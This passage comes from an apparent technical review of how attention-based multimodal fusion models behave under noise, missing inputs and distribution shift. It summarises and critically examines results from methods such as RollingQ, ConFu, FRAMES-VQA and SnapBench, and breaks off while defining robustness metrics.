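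It is less clear that the gain comes from better clip-by-clip weighting. Replacing the learned attention weights with averaged ones improved the plain model by 1.2 points on Kinetics-Sounds, so its learned preference was reducing accuracy. On CREMA-D, where audio alone is much more accurate than video alone (47.6% against 36.3%), the same change lowered accuracy by 2.3 points. With RollingQ, averaging lowered accuracy by less than one point, so most of its accuracy on clean clips must come from something other than adaptive weights. Better features are the obvious candidate, but the evidence for them is also thin, because accuracy with video alone rose only from 40.3% to 42.1% in the blocking test.

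Adaptive weights should matter more when input quality varies. In this setting, RollingQ raised the correlation between the layer's attention and noise to 0.78 on Kinetics-Sounds and 0.76 on CREMA-D. The table shows accuracy on Kinetics-Sounds as Gaussian noise in the audio increased.

| Noise level | One attention layer | With RollingQ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67.0% | 69.3% |
| 0.25 | 62.7% | 67.2% |
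| 0.50 | 52.9% | 58.2% |
| 0.75 | 43.2% | 47.5% |
| 1.00 | 34.7% | 40.6% |

RollingQ outscored the plain model at every noise level, although the noise was absent from training. A network trained on video alone scores 57.0% regardless of audio noise. The plain model fell below that score at noise level 0.50, and RollingQ did so at 0.75. Balanced training made attention more responsive, but at full noise RollingQ still scored 16 points lower than the video-only network.

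Ni and colleagues call this experiment test-time adaptation, but the procedure they describe leaves the model unchanged during testing. They add noise only to the favoured modality. It would also be useful to test noise on the neglected one, because damage to either modality can hurt the performance of a model that has learned to rely on both.

### Bringing the token distributions together

RollingQ moves the query, and the keys follow. In *Wasserstein Modality Alignment Makes Your Multimodal Transformer More Robust*, Zhi, Sun and colleagues (2025) start from a similar diagnosis but act on the tokens. They found that a transformer that fuses modalities through joint attention alone comes to rely too heavily on one of them, which makes it fragile when inputs are noisy or missing. They point out that joint attention uses a mechanism designed for tokens of a single kind and has no step that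 brings different modalities into a common form.

The method measures how far apart the two sets of tokens are with the Wasserstein distance. One can think of each set as a pile of sand spread over the token positions, and the distance as the least work needed to reshape one pile into the other. In its simplest form,

**W = min Σᵢⱼ Tᵢⱼ·‖xᵢ − yⱼ‖**

where xᵢ and yⱼ are tokens of the two modalities and Tᵢⱼ is the amount of sand moved from one to the other. The minimum is over all plans T that use up the first pile and complete the second. For example, suppose that tokens are single numbers, with two audio tokens at 4 and 8 and two video tokens both at 6. Their averages are identical, but each audio token has to move by 2, so the distance is 2. This sensitivity is useful because attention weights also depend on the spread of the scores.

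Training adds the distance to the task loss as a regularisation penalty, which pushes the network to solve the task with token vectors that occupy the same region whichever modality they come from. This penalty adds no trainable parameters, unlike the Q-Former in the vision-language model BLIP-2, a separate module that learns to translate image features for a language model.

In a 2024 workshop version of the paper, the method improved on its baseline by an average of 0.9% in standard tests, 2.5% with noise and 2.1% with missing modalities, across four datasets with two or three modalities each. The noisy and missing-modality tests were separate from the standard ones, which suggests that both shifts were new to the model. The gain under noise was nearly three times the gain on ordinary inputs, so alignment seems to add some robustness beyond a general improvement, but it is still small next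 to losses of 30 points or more under heavy noise, such as those on Kinetics-Sounds. The 2025 version also compares the method with late fusion and reports improvements over every baseline on all four datasets.

Alignment in training probably has limits. It does not directly teach the model which input is reliable when the model is used, and corruption can push tokens out of the shared region again. A strong penalty might also erase information that only one modality has, such as colour, which is absent from audio.

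The general idea is older than this method. *Learning Unseen Modality Interaction* (2023) used a loss that draws the features of different modalities into a common space. It did better than a plain multimodal transformer both when Gaussian noise was added to one modality in every test video and when the test combined modalities that never occurred together in training. Under noise, it also did better than late fusion. A recent version of the idea, *Binding Multiple Modalities via Multimodal Wasserstein Barycenter* (2026), aligns each modality with a barycentre, the distribution with the smallest total Wasserstein distance to all of them. When an input is missing, the method computes the barycentre from the others. Its classifier was trained on VGGSound with both sound and video, then tested without video. Accuracy fell less than with the older alignment methods and the missing-modality methods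 in the comparison.

### Contrastive training of fused representations

Contrastive training, which was part of CAV-MAE's pretraining, aligns the vectors of matching examples instead of whole distributions. Koutoupis, Zervou and colleagues (2025), in *The More, the Merrier*, extended this to fused vectors with a method called ConFu. For images, sounds and text, the loss is

**L = (1 − λ)·L_pair + λ·L_fused**

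ConFu's training loss has two terms. The first aligns each pair of modalities. The second combines two modalities into one vector and aligns it with the third, such as a combined image and sound with a caption. The researchers mostly set the weight λ to 0.5. The second term helps the network learn relations that no pair reveals. In a synthetic test where a third signal depended on whether two others differed, ConFu learned the relation, while a model trained only on pairs stayed at chance.

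ConFu's fusion step is a small two-layer network with no attention, so its results cannot show how to fix an attention layer. They are still a useful comparison because they show how much robustness a training objective can provide by itself. Koutoupis and colleagues trained on 149,681 combinations of clean image, recording and caption, and tested on SSW60, a set of bird videos from 60 species. They then added Gaussian noise to the test images. At a signal-to-noise ratio of 20 decibels (dB), the image has 100 times the power of the noise, and at 10 dB it has ten times.

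| Image noise | ConFu | Symile | TRIANGLE | Image only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.4% | 60.2% | 64.1% | 69.0% |
| 20 dB | 45.4% | 40.9% | 26.5% | 35.4% |
| 15 dB | 33.1% | 27.9% | 7.2% | 13.2% |
| 10 dB | 30.2% | 21.2% | 3.4% | 5.5% |

Symile and TRIANGLE are earlier methods that align three modalities with a single measure of joint similarity. The last column comes from a network trained on pairs and tested on images alone.

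At 20 dB, ConFu beat both the noisy image alone and clean sound alone (31.1%), so fusion was still helping. At 10 dB it scored 30.3%, almost the same as with sound alone. A fixed network with no attention had in effect relied on the undamaged modality, which the attention models on Kinetics-Sounds failed to do. The bird data are an easier case in one way, because only the images were noisy. They were originally the stronger modality, but under heavy noise they had little left to contribute.

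Koutoupis and colleagues conclude that ConFu is more stable than its rivals. ConFu is the most accurate at every noise level, but Symile, which starts 11 points lower, loses fewer points at each level (19 against ConFu's 26 at 20 dB). Even quite light noise greatly reduces the accuracy of all the methods. This suggests that the problem lies in the image encoders, which were trained without data augmentation (the common practice of varying training images by distorting them), and no fusion objective can restore information that an encoder has lost.

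Adding noise to the sound barely affected ConFu, which still scored 71.2% at 10 dB. This is weak evidence of robustness, because vision dominates this dataset and only about 2% of clips were solved by sound alone. TRIANGLE's score also barely moved, which the researchers attribute to the method largely ignoring sound.

Alignment can encourage dependence on one modality. If training has already made image and sound vectors similar, the fusion network can copy either one and still match the caption. Koutoupis and colleagues suspected such a shortcut and tried randomly blanking some features before fusion. On the sentiment dataset MOSI, this improved retrieval in all nine combinations of query and target, by 0.9 to 7.3 points. It made little difference to retrieval on a humour dataset and reduced it on a sarcasm dataset. These mixed results qualify the case for using alignment to correct over-reliance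 on one modality, at least when a separate fusion network combines the aligned vectors.

### Training for missing inputs

A joint layer can still run when a modality is missing, but the model may not have learned to use the remaining modality well. In *Are Multimodal Transformers Robust to Missing Modality?*, Ma, Ren and colleagues (2022) tested this with ViLT, a transformer that processes image patches and words together from the first layer. They trained it on complete image-text pairs, then removed the text from 70% of the test examples.

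| Dataset | All inputs | Text for 30% | Trained on images only |
|---|---|---|---|
| MM-IMDb (film genres, F1) | 55.3 | 31.2 | 35.0 |
| Food-101 (dishes, accuracy) | 91.9% | 65.9% | 71.5% |
| Hateful Memes (AUROC) | 70.2 | 60.2 | 56.3 |

On two of the three datasets, a model given every image and some of the text did worse than a model trained without text. On Food-101, if the model still got 91.9% of the examples with text right, it must have got about 55% of the others right. A second test with text for only 10% of examples gives the same figure. A network trained on images alone gets 71.5%, so training with text lowered image-only accuracy by about 17 points. On Kinetics-Sounds, video-only accuracy fell by about as much.

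Ma and colleagues also varied the layer at which the modalities were fused. With text available for 30% of examples, fusing at the first layer was better on Hateful Memes (60.2 against 57.8), and fusing at the last layer was better on Food-101 (69.1% against 65.9%). On MM-IMDb early fusion was only 0.2 ahead, and an automatic search later selected late fusion. They concluded that no single strategy is best for all datasets. Their explanation is that memes have to be read as a combination of picture and words, which takes many layers of interaction, whereas a plot summary is usually enough to identify a film's genre.

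Their remedy trains one network on three tasks at once. It has three class tokens: one attends to everything, one only to the image and one only to the text. Each token makes its own prediction and has its own loss, so the network has to learn to predict from the image alone. The improvement depended on the masks that keep the modalities apart. On MM-IMDb with 10% of the text, the method scored 37.3 with the masks and 23.0 without them, while unmodified ViLT scored 23.1. Adding only the search for the best fusion depth lowered the score to 17.3.

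When 10% of the Food-101 examples had text, Ma and colleagues' method reached 73.3%. A much simpler system that used the original ViLT when there was text and the image-only network when there was not would do as well, at 0.1 × 91.9 + 0.9 × 71.5, or 73.5%. But their method needs only one network instead of two. They acknowledge that it can only ensure the combined model is no worse than a single-modality one. The masked tasks had also simulated missing text in training, so it was no longer a new condition.

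Caruso, Guarrasi and Soda (2026), in *Resilient Vision-Tabular Multimodal Learning under Modality Missingness*, applied masking to hospital data. They paired 62,071 chest X-rays with patient records (age, vital signs, a short description of the complaint and so on) and trained a model to recognise 14 findings, such as pneumonia. An image encoder turns each X-ray into two tokens, and the record supplies 381. A two-layer transformer then fuses them with a modified attention formula:

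**ReLU(softmax(QKᵀ/√d + log M) + log Mᵀ) V**

Every row of M marks present tokens with 1 and missing tokens with 0. Adding log M to the scores leaves those for present keys unchanged, because log 1 is zero, and gives missing keys no weight, because log 0 is minus infinity. Softmax then divides all the weight among the present keys. If three keys have scaled scores of 2, 1 and 1, their weights are 58%, 21% and 21%. If the third is missing, the first two get 73% and 27%. The transposed mask then sets the rows for missing queries to minus infinity, and ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, turns those values into zeros. A missing token therefore neither gives nor receives attention. In the emotion-recognition experiment described earlier, by contrast, streams filled with zeros received more than their share of attention.

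The second ingredient is modality dropout, which randomly removes either the X-ray or the record during training for 30% of the patients who have both. This prevents the model from relying entirely on the X-ray and trains the classifier on incomplete inputs.

Caruso and colleagues compared this design with three alternatives. Max pooling keeps the largest number in each position across the vectors of the available modalities. Switching uses a separate model for each combination of inputs. Zero filling replaces a missing modality with zeros. The scores below are weighted AUC, which reflects how reliably a model ranks patients with a finding above patients without it. A score of 50 means the ranking is no better than chance.

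| Missing at test time | Masked attention | Max pooling | Switching | Zero filling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 82.6 | 82.3 | 82.0 | 82.0 |
| Half of the records | 80.3 | 81.3 | 79.3 | 73.8 |
| All records | 80.1 | 80.8 | 78.4 | 68.3 |
| Half of the X-rays | 73.8 | 71.4 | 72.6 | 72.6 |
| All X-rays | 71.8 | 64.6 | 72.3 | 69.0 |

With no records, the masked model scored 80.1, above the 78.4 of a model trained only on X-rays. Joint training had improved its performance on images, the reverse of what happened to ViLT. With no X-rays, its score matched that of a model trained only on records (72.3), within the uncertainty of the scores. Max pooling did better than the masked model whenever records were missing, but its score fell steeply when X-rays were missing, whereas the masked model had no comparable weakness with either modality missing.

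These alternatives also used a simpler fusion network, which could account for some of the differences. A fairer comparison kept the transformer and changed only the handling of missing data, from masking to zero filling. The score without records dropped to 55.8, close to chance, so the masking matters. No experiment removed modality dropout alone, so its share of the benefit is unknown.

A second stress test removed data during training and tested on complete patients. With X-rays missing for 75% of training patients, the masked model scored 80.6, switching 78.5 and max pooling 57.8. Averaging the predictions of separate image and record models scored slightly higher than all three, at 80.9. When records were missing for 75% instead, the masked model lost only 0.3 points.

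These tests used only kinds of shift that were already present in training. Modality dropout had removed whole modalities, and half of the patients' records had no description. The researchers also removed data at random, whereas in a hospital the reason a test is missing is often informative. Doctors may skip an X-ray because a patient seems well or is too ill to move. The researchers note that their model does not represent this.

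The thesis *Robust Multimodal Learning With Heterogeneous and Missing Modalities* describes a different approach, in which proxy tokens stand in for a missing modality by attending to those that are present. It also describes small adapters that adjust a trained model with fewer than 1% additional parameters. As with masking, the system has to know which modality is missing. This is easy when a file is absent, but the mask M does not exclude a badly blurred X-ray.

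## Attention in vision-language models under shift

In vision-language models, the shift is often in the text. For example, a model trained on questions such as "What color is the cat?" may be asked to name the delivery company on a van. The task now requires reading, though the photograph can be as sharp as any in the training set. Under this kind of shift, question tokens attend more to the image. In CAV-MAE, by contrast, blurring the video made cross-attention scores fall further below self-attention scores. The two studies changed different things and measured attention differently, which may explain the apparent contradiction.

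### One model, nine shifted datasets

*FRAMES-VQA* fine-tunes PaliGemma-3B on VQAv2, which has 443,752 training questions about everyday photographs. Ten people answered each question, and a model's answer earns full marks if at least three of them gave it. The fine-tuning uses LoRA, which keeps the original weights fixed and trains small additions to them. Here, the additions are only in the attention layers. The paper then tests the model on nine other datasets.

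| Dataset | What changes | Before fine-tuning | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| VQAv2 | Nothing | 54.4% | 86.3% |
| IV-VQA | An irrelevant object is gone from the image | 64.0% | 94.4% |
| CV-VQA | A relevant object is gone, so the answer changes | 44.7% | 69.4% |
| VQA-Rephrasings | The wording of the question | 50.1% | 78.9% |
| VQA-CP | Which answers are common for each type of question | 54.3% | 86.2% |
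| VQA-CE | Shortcuts from question and image give wrong answers | 30.7% | 71.7% |
| AdVQA | People wrote the questions to fool a model | 30.5% | 49.8% |
| TextVQA | Answers require reading text in the image | 14.9% | 42.1% |
| VizWiz | Users' own photographs, often of poor quality | 16.8% | 22.9% |
| OK-VQA | Answers require outside knowledge | 28.6% | 48.3% |

The last three are the "far" datasets, whose images and questions both come from other sources. Fine-tuning improved accuracy on all nine shifted datasets, so it did not trade robustness for accuracy on VQAv2. The labels in the table do not reliably indicate difficulty, since the tuned model did better on IV-VQA than on VQAv2, and equally well on VQA-CP.

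To measure how unusual an example is, the researchers averaged the model's final-layer token vectors into one vector z and calculated its Mahalanobis distance from the training data:

**S = √((z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ))**

Here μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of the training vectors. A deviation counts for more in directions where the training data vary little. In one dimension, if the mean is 10 and the standard deviation is 2, a value of 16 is at distance 3. Across datasets, the distance of image and question together correlated at −0.78 with the fine-tuned model's accuracy.

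Most of the shift in the benchmark is in the questions. Of its nine datasets, only VizWiz has images clearly unlike those in VQAv2, and the benchmark adds no fog, blur or noise to the images. Among the examples with the most unusual combination of image and question, 61% had an unusual question and 24% had an unusual image, with 15% counted in both groups.

### The Modality Importance ratio

For each token, *FRAMES-VQA* divides the attention weight that goes to the question by the weight that goes to the image:

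**MI = (total weight on question tokens) / (total weight on image tokens)**

The researchers call this ratio Modality Importance (MI). A token that puts 60% of its weight on the question and 40% on the image has an MI of 1.5, and an even split gives 1. They averaged MI separately over question tokens and image tokens, then compared examples below and above a Mahalanobis distance of 60. Each pair in the table lists the figure for familiar examples first, then the figure for shifted ones.

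| Model | MI of question tokens | MI of image tokens | Accuracy, six near datasets | Accuracy, three far datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained only | 2.37 → 1.93 | 0.90 → 0.85 | 45.7% | 20.1% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 1.90 → 1.42 | 0.75 → 0.66 | 75.1% | 37.8% |
| Output layer only | 2.10 → 1.60 | 0.71 → 0.66 | 67.4% | 30.2% |
| Output layer, then the rest | 2.40 → 1.51 | 0.94 → 0.78 | 73.4% | 31.2% |
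| FTP | 2.72 → 1.97 | 0.93 → 0.89 | 72.3% | 42.0% |
| SPD | 1.93 → 1.42 | 0.61 → 0.57 | 75.9% | 38.9% |

In every model, question tokens attended more to the image on shifted examples. If all tokens had the average ratio, the image's share of their attention would rise from 30% to 34% in the pretrained model and from 34% to 41% in the model with ordinary fine-tuning. Image tokens' attention changed less. In the model with ordinary fine-tuning, the question's share of it fell from 43% to 40% on shifted examples.

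The researchers suggest that on familiar examples the model relies on shortcuts in the text and makes less use of the image. For example, a model trained on thousands of questions about the color of a banana can answer another with little use of the image. But the shifted questions may simply require more attention to the image. Many are about lettering, brand names or the sum of two numbers on sports jerseys, which a model can answer well only by attending closely to the image. The ratio alone is not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

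An average of ratios can also exaggerate a small change. Suppose nine question tokens split their attention evenly between text and image, and a tenth token gives 95% to the text. Their text-to-image ratios are 1 and 19, so the average is 2.8. If the tenth token's text share drops to 90%, its ratio falls to 9 and the average to 1.8, but the image's mean share rises only from 45.5% to 46%. Because large ratios pull up the average, the image shares calculated from the table are minimum estimates. The ratio also depends on question length, since more question tokens can receive more attention, and the comparison does not adjust for this.

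The two groups are probably also very unequal in size. *FRAMES-VQA* describes the cut-off of 60 as roughly the median, yet the ratios for all examples are almost the same as those for the familiar group (1.89 against 1.90 after ordinary fine-tuning). If the overall ratios are averages over examples, the shifted group can contain only a few percent of them. The three far datasets make up 1.6% of the total, so the shifted group's ratios may largely describe those three.

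### Robustness and attention within a modality

FTP and SPD are fine-tuning methods that keep the model close to its pretrained weights. FTP learns a limit on how far each layer can move from them. If a layer has moved a distance of 2 and its limit is 1.5, FTP keeps the direction of the change and shortens it to 1.5. SPD pulls back only those layers where the latest gradient step points back towards the pretrained weights. SPD was the most accurate method on VQAv2 and on average across the near datasets. FTP did worse than ordinary fine-tuning there but was the best on the far datasets.

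SPD's image tokens gave the largest share of attention to other image tokens, and FTP's question tokens gave the largest share to other question tokens. Based on these results, *FRAMES-VQA* cautiously hypothesizes that models are more robust when each modality attends mainly to itself.

The table gives the hypothesis little support. SPD and FTP are each extreme on one ratio but not the other. SPD's question tokens behave much like those of the ordinarily tuned model, and FTP's image tokens attend to the question more than that model's do. The model with the output layer tuned first has the second-highest question ratio of the five tuned models and the second-lowest accuracy on the far datasets. Across those five models, the rank correlation is 0.2 between the question ratio on all examples and far accuracy, and −0.3 between the image ratio and near accuracy. Both correlations have the sign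 the hypothesis predicts, but five models are too few for either to mean much.

The results also don't fully support the claim that robust methods make the combined representation less sensitive to a shift in one modality. The correlation between the question's distance and the combined distance was 0.48 after ordinary fine-tuning, 0.51 with SPD and 0.58 with FTP, so by this measure both methods made the combined representation slightly more sensitive to the question. For images, however, SPD had the lowest correlation, at 0.17.

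The accuracy results are better supported than the attention hypothesis. When the researchers fully fine-tuned PaliGemma on a tenth of VQAv2, FTP and SPD each scored about six points higher than ordinary fine-tuning on the far datasets. On LLaVA-7B, SPD still beat ordinary fine-tuning, but FTP did worse. A general explanation of robustness based on attention would have to account for FTP's reversal, and the published attention ratios cover only PaliGemma.

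### Comparing PaliGemma with CAV-MAE

Zhao and colleagues measured raw scores in CAV-MAE, while *FRAMES-VQA* measures ratios of attention weights. Raw cross-attention scores can fall while the weight on the other modality rises. For example, a question token might give 34% of its weight to the image before a shift lowers its scaled scores with text keys by 0.59 and with image keys by 0.30. Because the text scores fall further, softmax raises the image's share to 41%. If the scores between image tokens have not changed, the attention gap for image keys also widens by 0.30 in scaled units. The same layer can therefore show both a wider gap in raw scores and more attention weight on the other modality.

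The attention weights in the two models also change in more similar ways than the headline results suggest. Under shift, PaliGemma's cross-attention rises from question to image and falls from image to question, so both kinds of query attend more to the image. Under fog, CAV-MAE's cross-attention falls from audio to video and rises from video to audio, so both kinds attend more to the audio. Because cross-attention rises in one direction and falls in the other in each model, it is more informative to ask which modality gains attention than whether cross-attention as a whole rises or falls.

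| Model and shift | Gains weight | Is it the less shifted modality? | Does it have more tokens? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAV-MAE, fog on the video | Audio | Yes | Yes |
| CAV-MAE, traffic noise on the audio | Audio | No | Yes |
| PaliGemma, mostly unfamiliar questions | Image | Usually | Yes |

All three rows would be consistent with flattening, in which attention spreads more evenly across tokens, while only two are consistent with attention shifting away from the shifted modality. At the image size used in *FRAMES-VQA*, PaliGemma has 256 image tokens and perhaps ten question tokens, so perfectly even attention would put about 96% of the weight on the image. Any flattening would move the weight toward that share. Three cases are too few to decide between the explanations, and the published ratios do not show how concentrated the attention is, but flattening would explain the results without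 a different rule for each kind of model.

CAV-MAE and PaliGemma also differ in where the modalities first mix, which affects what "within-modality" means. CAV-MAE's audio and video tokens first interact in the layer where Yang and colleagues measured attention, while PaliGemma's image and text tokens interact from the first layer of the language model. By the tenth layer, a question token can already carry information about the image, and another question token that attends to it receives that information indirectly. A high ratio of attention on text to attention on the image in a late layer therefore does not necessarily mean that the model isn't using the image.

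So the evidence is not contradictory. It would be if PaliGemma's question tokens also attended more to the image when the image was blurred and the question stayed the same, but *FRAMES-VQA* does not include that comparison.

### Attention when the text is corrupted

*SnapBench* (Chen, Ye and colleagues, 2026) measures how corrupted inputs affect retrieval. The task imitates a phone user who photographs something and asks a short question, such as "What kind of fish is this?" A retrieval model then has to find the right item among 9,085 captioned images. Each of the 1,145 queries has 45 corrupted versions of the photograph and eight of the question. The text corruptions include typing errors ("gish" for "fish"), repeated words and replacing the whole question with "What is this?" The correct results are the same for every version, so any change in accuracy comes from the corruption.

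The researchers measured the share of attention on image tokens in eight models, with no question, a clean question and three kinds of corrupted question. They did not corrupt the images in this test.

| Models | Image share without a question | Image share with a question |
|---|---|---|
| GME (two sizes) | About 98% | About 98% |
| Ops-MM (two sizes), RzenEmbed, UME-R1 | Intermediate | 15 to 20 points lower |
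| Qwen3-VL-Embedding (two sizes) | 5% to 11% | About 3% |

Within each model, attention depended on whether text was present and hardly at all on whether the question was corrupted. Similarly, CAV-MAE's fusion layer did not shift attention away from audio corrupted by traffic noise.

Models whose image share fell more when a question was added also tended to lose more retrieval accuracy. The correlation was 0.628 with a p-value of 0.26, so it could easily be chance. A correlation of this size gives that p-value with five models, but with eight it would give about 0.10, which is still not significant. Chen and colleagues call the correlation consistent with the idea that over-reliance on text makes models vulnerable, which is fair, but it is also consistent with many other ideas.

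The share of attention a model gives an input is also a poor measure of how much the model uses it. Qwen3-VL-Embedding-2B puts about 3% of its attention on the image when the input includes a question. Yet it ranked a correct item first for 64.6% of queries when given both the image and the question, compared with 16.2% when given the question alone, so most of its correct rankings depended on the image. Information from the image may reach the output through a few well-placed tokens, or through other tokens that absorbed it in earlier layers.

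The accuracy results show why attention that ignores text quality may do limited harm here. Averaged over all 16 models in the benchmark, corrupting the question left accuracy almost unchanged, at about 63% to 64%. Corrupting the photograph lowered accuracy from 63.2% to 57.9%, and by 11.2 points at the highest severity. A question like "What flower is this?" does not help distinguish a tulip from a rose, so corrupting it removed little useful information.

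Chen and colleagues argue that vague questions hurt retrieval. Searching with the photograph alone was 11.2 points more accurate on average than searching with the photograph and the question, but that comparison also removes the captions from the gallery. When the gallery keeps its captions, accuracy across models averages 61.7% for the photograph alone and 63.2% for the photograph with the question. Adding the question hurt some models badly, CLIP most of all, and helped others. In GME-7B, replacing the vague question with the answer itself ("A tulip.") shrank the deficit from 7.7 points to 0.2. This shows that specific text is useful, but not that vague text caused the whole deficit.

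Corrupting both inputs together lowered accuracy by an average of 13.6 points, more than twice the 6.0 points expected from adding the separate losses. Eleven of the 16 models lost more than the sum. The results range from a 41-point loss in GME-7B to a gain of almost 10 points in VLM2Vec-Full, so the average describes few of the models. Still, the results show that separate tests of each modality cannot predict the joint result.

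The benchmark includes a simple remedy, MOOR, which reweights the model's similarity scores for each query without changing its attention. It starts from the image-to-image score and weights the text scores according to how well they agree with it. Over all the clean and corrupted conditions, MOOR averaged 69.8%, compared with 60.7% for equal weights. But a single fixed weight, chosen by searching over the dataset, reached 69.4%. Most of the improvement therefore came from giving the text less weight overall, and very little from adjusting the weight for each query. Choosing the best weight for every query with knowledge of the answers would give 80.1%, so better estimates of reliability could still improve results considerably.

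### A bound on the loss

Oh, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Multimodal LLMs Under Distribution Shifts*, work out how much a shift can cost without looking inside the model at all. They begin with mutual information, which measures how much knowing the query narrows down the response. If a model gives the same reply to everything, the mutual information is zero. Because some subjects naturally allow more varied answers than others, they subtract the mutual information between the queries and the correct responses:

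**EMI = I(query; model's response) − I(query; correct response)**

The loss from a shift is then the EMI on familiar data minus the EMI on shifted data. In the simpler of their two theorems, this loss is at most

**Ĥ(√D_image + √D_text) + 8Δ^¼**

D_image is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the familiar and shifted distributions of images, and D_text is the same divergence for questions. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and reaches its maximum of 0.69 when they do not overlap. Ĥ is the combined uncertainty of the correct answer and the model's answer, taken at the query where it is largest. Δ measures how far the model's overall mix of responses is from the correct mix, summed over the familiar and shifted data.

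Because of the square roots, quadrupling a divergence doubles its contribution. When both modalities shift, the bound rises by the sum of their two terms. Because it is an upper bound, a larger value does not necessarily mean a greater loss. It can also be very loose. If the model's response mix differs from the correct one by a divergence of 0.01 on each dataset, Δ is 0.02 and the last term alone is 3.0.

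The simpler theorem assumes that the relation between images and questions does not change. This rules out shifts in only the images or only the questions, the cases where one would most like to use it. If the questions keep the same distribution, and each question still comes with the same distribution of images, then the overall distribution of images cannot change. The same argument rules out a purely textual shift. Both kinds of shift need the general theorem, which adds terms for changes in how images and questions are paired and in the correct answers. Oh and colleagues nevertheless present single-modality shifts as special cases of the simpler theorem.

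They tested the simpler formula on four LLaVA models. The artificial shifts combined blurred or frosted images with typing errors or replaced words, and the natural ones combined harder photographs with questions in six other languages. The estimated bound correlated with the estimated loss at 0.746 across the artificial shifts and 0.565 across the natural ones. EMI also correlated with a conventional measure of how often GPT-4 prefers the model's answer to a reference answer, with rank correlations between 0.46 and 0.79. Because blurring an image without changing its question breaks the theorem's assumption, these correlations are best read as an empirical finding that distance from familiar data predicts loss, much as in *FRAMES-VQA*.

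The bound is of limited use for studying attention because it compares inputs with outputs. A model that attends to the wrong tokens can have the same loss as one that attends to the right tokens but processes them incorrectly. The bound is also compatible with the joint losses in *SnapBench*, since adding two terms in an upper bound does not imply that the actual losses add up.

### Information that the language model cannot use

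A model can also fail to use information from an image that has received plenty of attention. Billa (2026), in *Modality Collapse as Mismatched Decoding*, compares a multimodal language model to a radio receiver built for one kind of signal and given another. The language model learned to process text vectors. Vectors from an image or a recording may hold information along directions in which text vectors hardly vary, and the model has not learned to use it.

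The theory separates the information present in the representation from the information the model can extract:

**accessibility gap = I(Z; S) − GMI**

Generalised mutual information (GMI) is the most information about an attribute, such as a speaker's emotion, that a decoder with a fixed way of scoring answers can recover from a representation. Billa proves that the loss of this accessible information is bounded by a quantity proportional to L × W, where L is the decoder's sensitivity to changes in its input and W is the Wasserstein distance between the text vectors and those of the other modality.

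The clearest evidence comes from Ultravox, a speech model. A linear classifier trained on its final layer recognised a speaker's emotion in 55.7% of clips, so the layer contained the information. When asked to choose among six emotions, Ultravox was right 17.3% of the time, which is about chance. Billa then trained small additions to the language model on the emotion task, leaving the audio encoder and projection unchanged. Ultravox's accuracy rose to 61.8%, while the classifier's rose only to 63.2%, so most of the gain must have come from using information that was already available.

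Another experiment removed directions from the vectors that enter the language model. In Qwen2-Audio, five directions that text barely uses carried 97.6% of the variation in the audio vectors. Removing them lowered the model's loss by 0.1%, so almost all the variation was useless to the decoder. Removing five text-like directions, which carried 1.8% of the variation, raised the loss by 1.0%.

The same experiment is less convincing for vision. Removing 53 directions that text barely uses lowered the loss of one image model, Prismatic with a DINOv2 encoder, by 11.1%. Removing 53 random directions lowered it by only 5.1%, but those directions carried 39% of the variation, compared with 71% for the first set, so the two effects are similar per unit of variation removed. The changes in what a classifier could read from the image models' layers were also small, usually a few percent.

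The product L × W also ranks the models less well than Billa concludes. Prismatic with a SigLIP encoder, which has learned to match images with text, has a product of 53.7, compared with 20.2 for the DINOv2 version. A larger product should mean a larger loss, but the SigLIP version preserved visual information better. Billa attributes the SigLIP version's high product to greater sensitivity to text-like input, which is reasonable, but the product still can't be used by itself to rank the models.

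The mismatch in this theory is between text and another modality, and it exists even on ordinary inputs, so it differs from a shift between training and use. One could extend the theory by supposing that blur pushes image vectors further from the text vectors and so raises the bound, but Billa does not test that. The theory still matters for attempts to fix attention, because directing more weight to image tokens helps only if the language model can use their values. If it can't, the extra weight may add interference.

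### Making models attend more to images

Lee and Hwang's method selects training examples for which the image matters. Lee and Hwang (2026), in *Focusing Where Vision Matters*, score each word of a training answer by its visual information gain, or VIG:

**VIG = loss without the image − loss with the image**

A word's gain is the log of its probability with the image divided by its probability without it, where a heavily blurred image stands in for the missing one. If the model gives the word "white" a probability of 50% with the image and 2% without it, the gain is ln 25, or about 3.2. Words such as "of" have a gain close to zero. Training uses the 70% of image-and-text examples with the highest average gain, and within those it counts only the words whose gain is above the cutoff used to select the examples. For LLaVA-1.5 13B, this left about a fifth of the original words.

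The relevant test pairs a clear image with a description that points to the wrong answer. The table shows accuracy with the misleading description.

| Model | Ordinary training | VIG training |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 13B | 36.8% | 42.9% |
| ShareGPT4V 7B | 30.5% | 39.3% |

VIG training left LLaVA-1.5 13B's accuracy on clean questions about the same. When given misleading text, the model kept 53% of its clean accuracy with VIG training and 46% without it. The improvement is worthwhile, but the trained model still lost nearly half its correct answers. In LLaVA-1.5 7B, VIG training raised the share of clean accuracy retained by 12.9 percentage points, while a test-time method that compares predictions with and without the image raised it by 1.7.

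After VIG training, the models also gave a larger share of their attention to image tokens in every layer. Lee and Hwang measured this on ordinary photographs, not on the misleading examples, so the results don't show that the change in attention explains the models' resistance to bad text. Training on different words would also alter the value vectors and the later layers, which could contribute to that resistance.

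The test covers only the easier case, in which the text is wrong and the image is clear. A model that relies more on the image should do better there, but it could do worse when the camera is fogged and the description is accurate. The blurred images do not prevent this, because they are used to score the training data and the model never learns to answer from them.

*RAVE* (Leng, Ma and colleagues, 2026) changes attention directly by adding a learned number between −1 and 1 to the scaled score of each image key before softmax. The number depends on both the query and the key, and the method applies it in a quarter of the attention heads. If a head gives 34% of its weight to the image, adding 1 to every image score raises the share to 58%, and subtracting 1 lowers it to 16%. This range is far wider than the shifts in *FRAMES-VQA* or in the fog experiment, so the method could easily offset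 them.

RAVE could in principle turn attention away from a damaged part of a picture, because the number it adds can vary by image patch. Whether it does so is an open question. The nine benchmarks in Leng and colleagues' main comparison provide no evidence about robustness, because they test ordinary reading, chart and reasoning tasks without corruption or a measured shift. RAVE also learns from the usual next-word loss, which doesn't reward recognising damage if the training images are clean.

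## Measuring how well fusion survives a shift

Under a shift, either attention or accuracy can change with little or no change in the other, so measuring robustness has to start with accuracy.

### Accuracy kept and accuracy lost

Maharana and colleagues score robustness in two ways. Both use the drop in accuracy, in percentage points, from clean to shifted data:

**absolute robustness = 1 − drop/100**

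**relative robustness = 1 − drop/(clean accuracy)**

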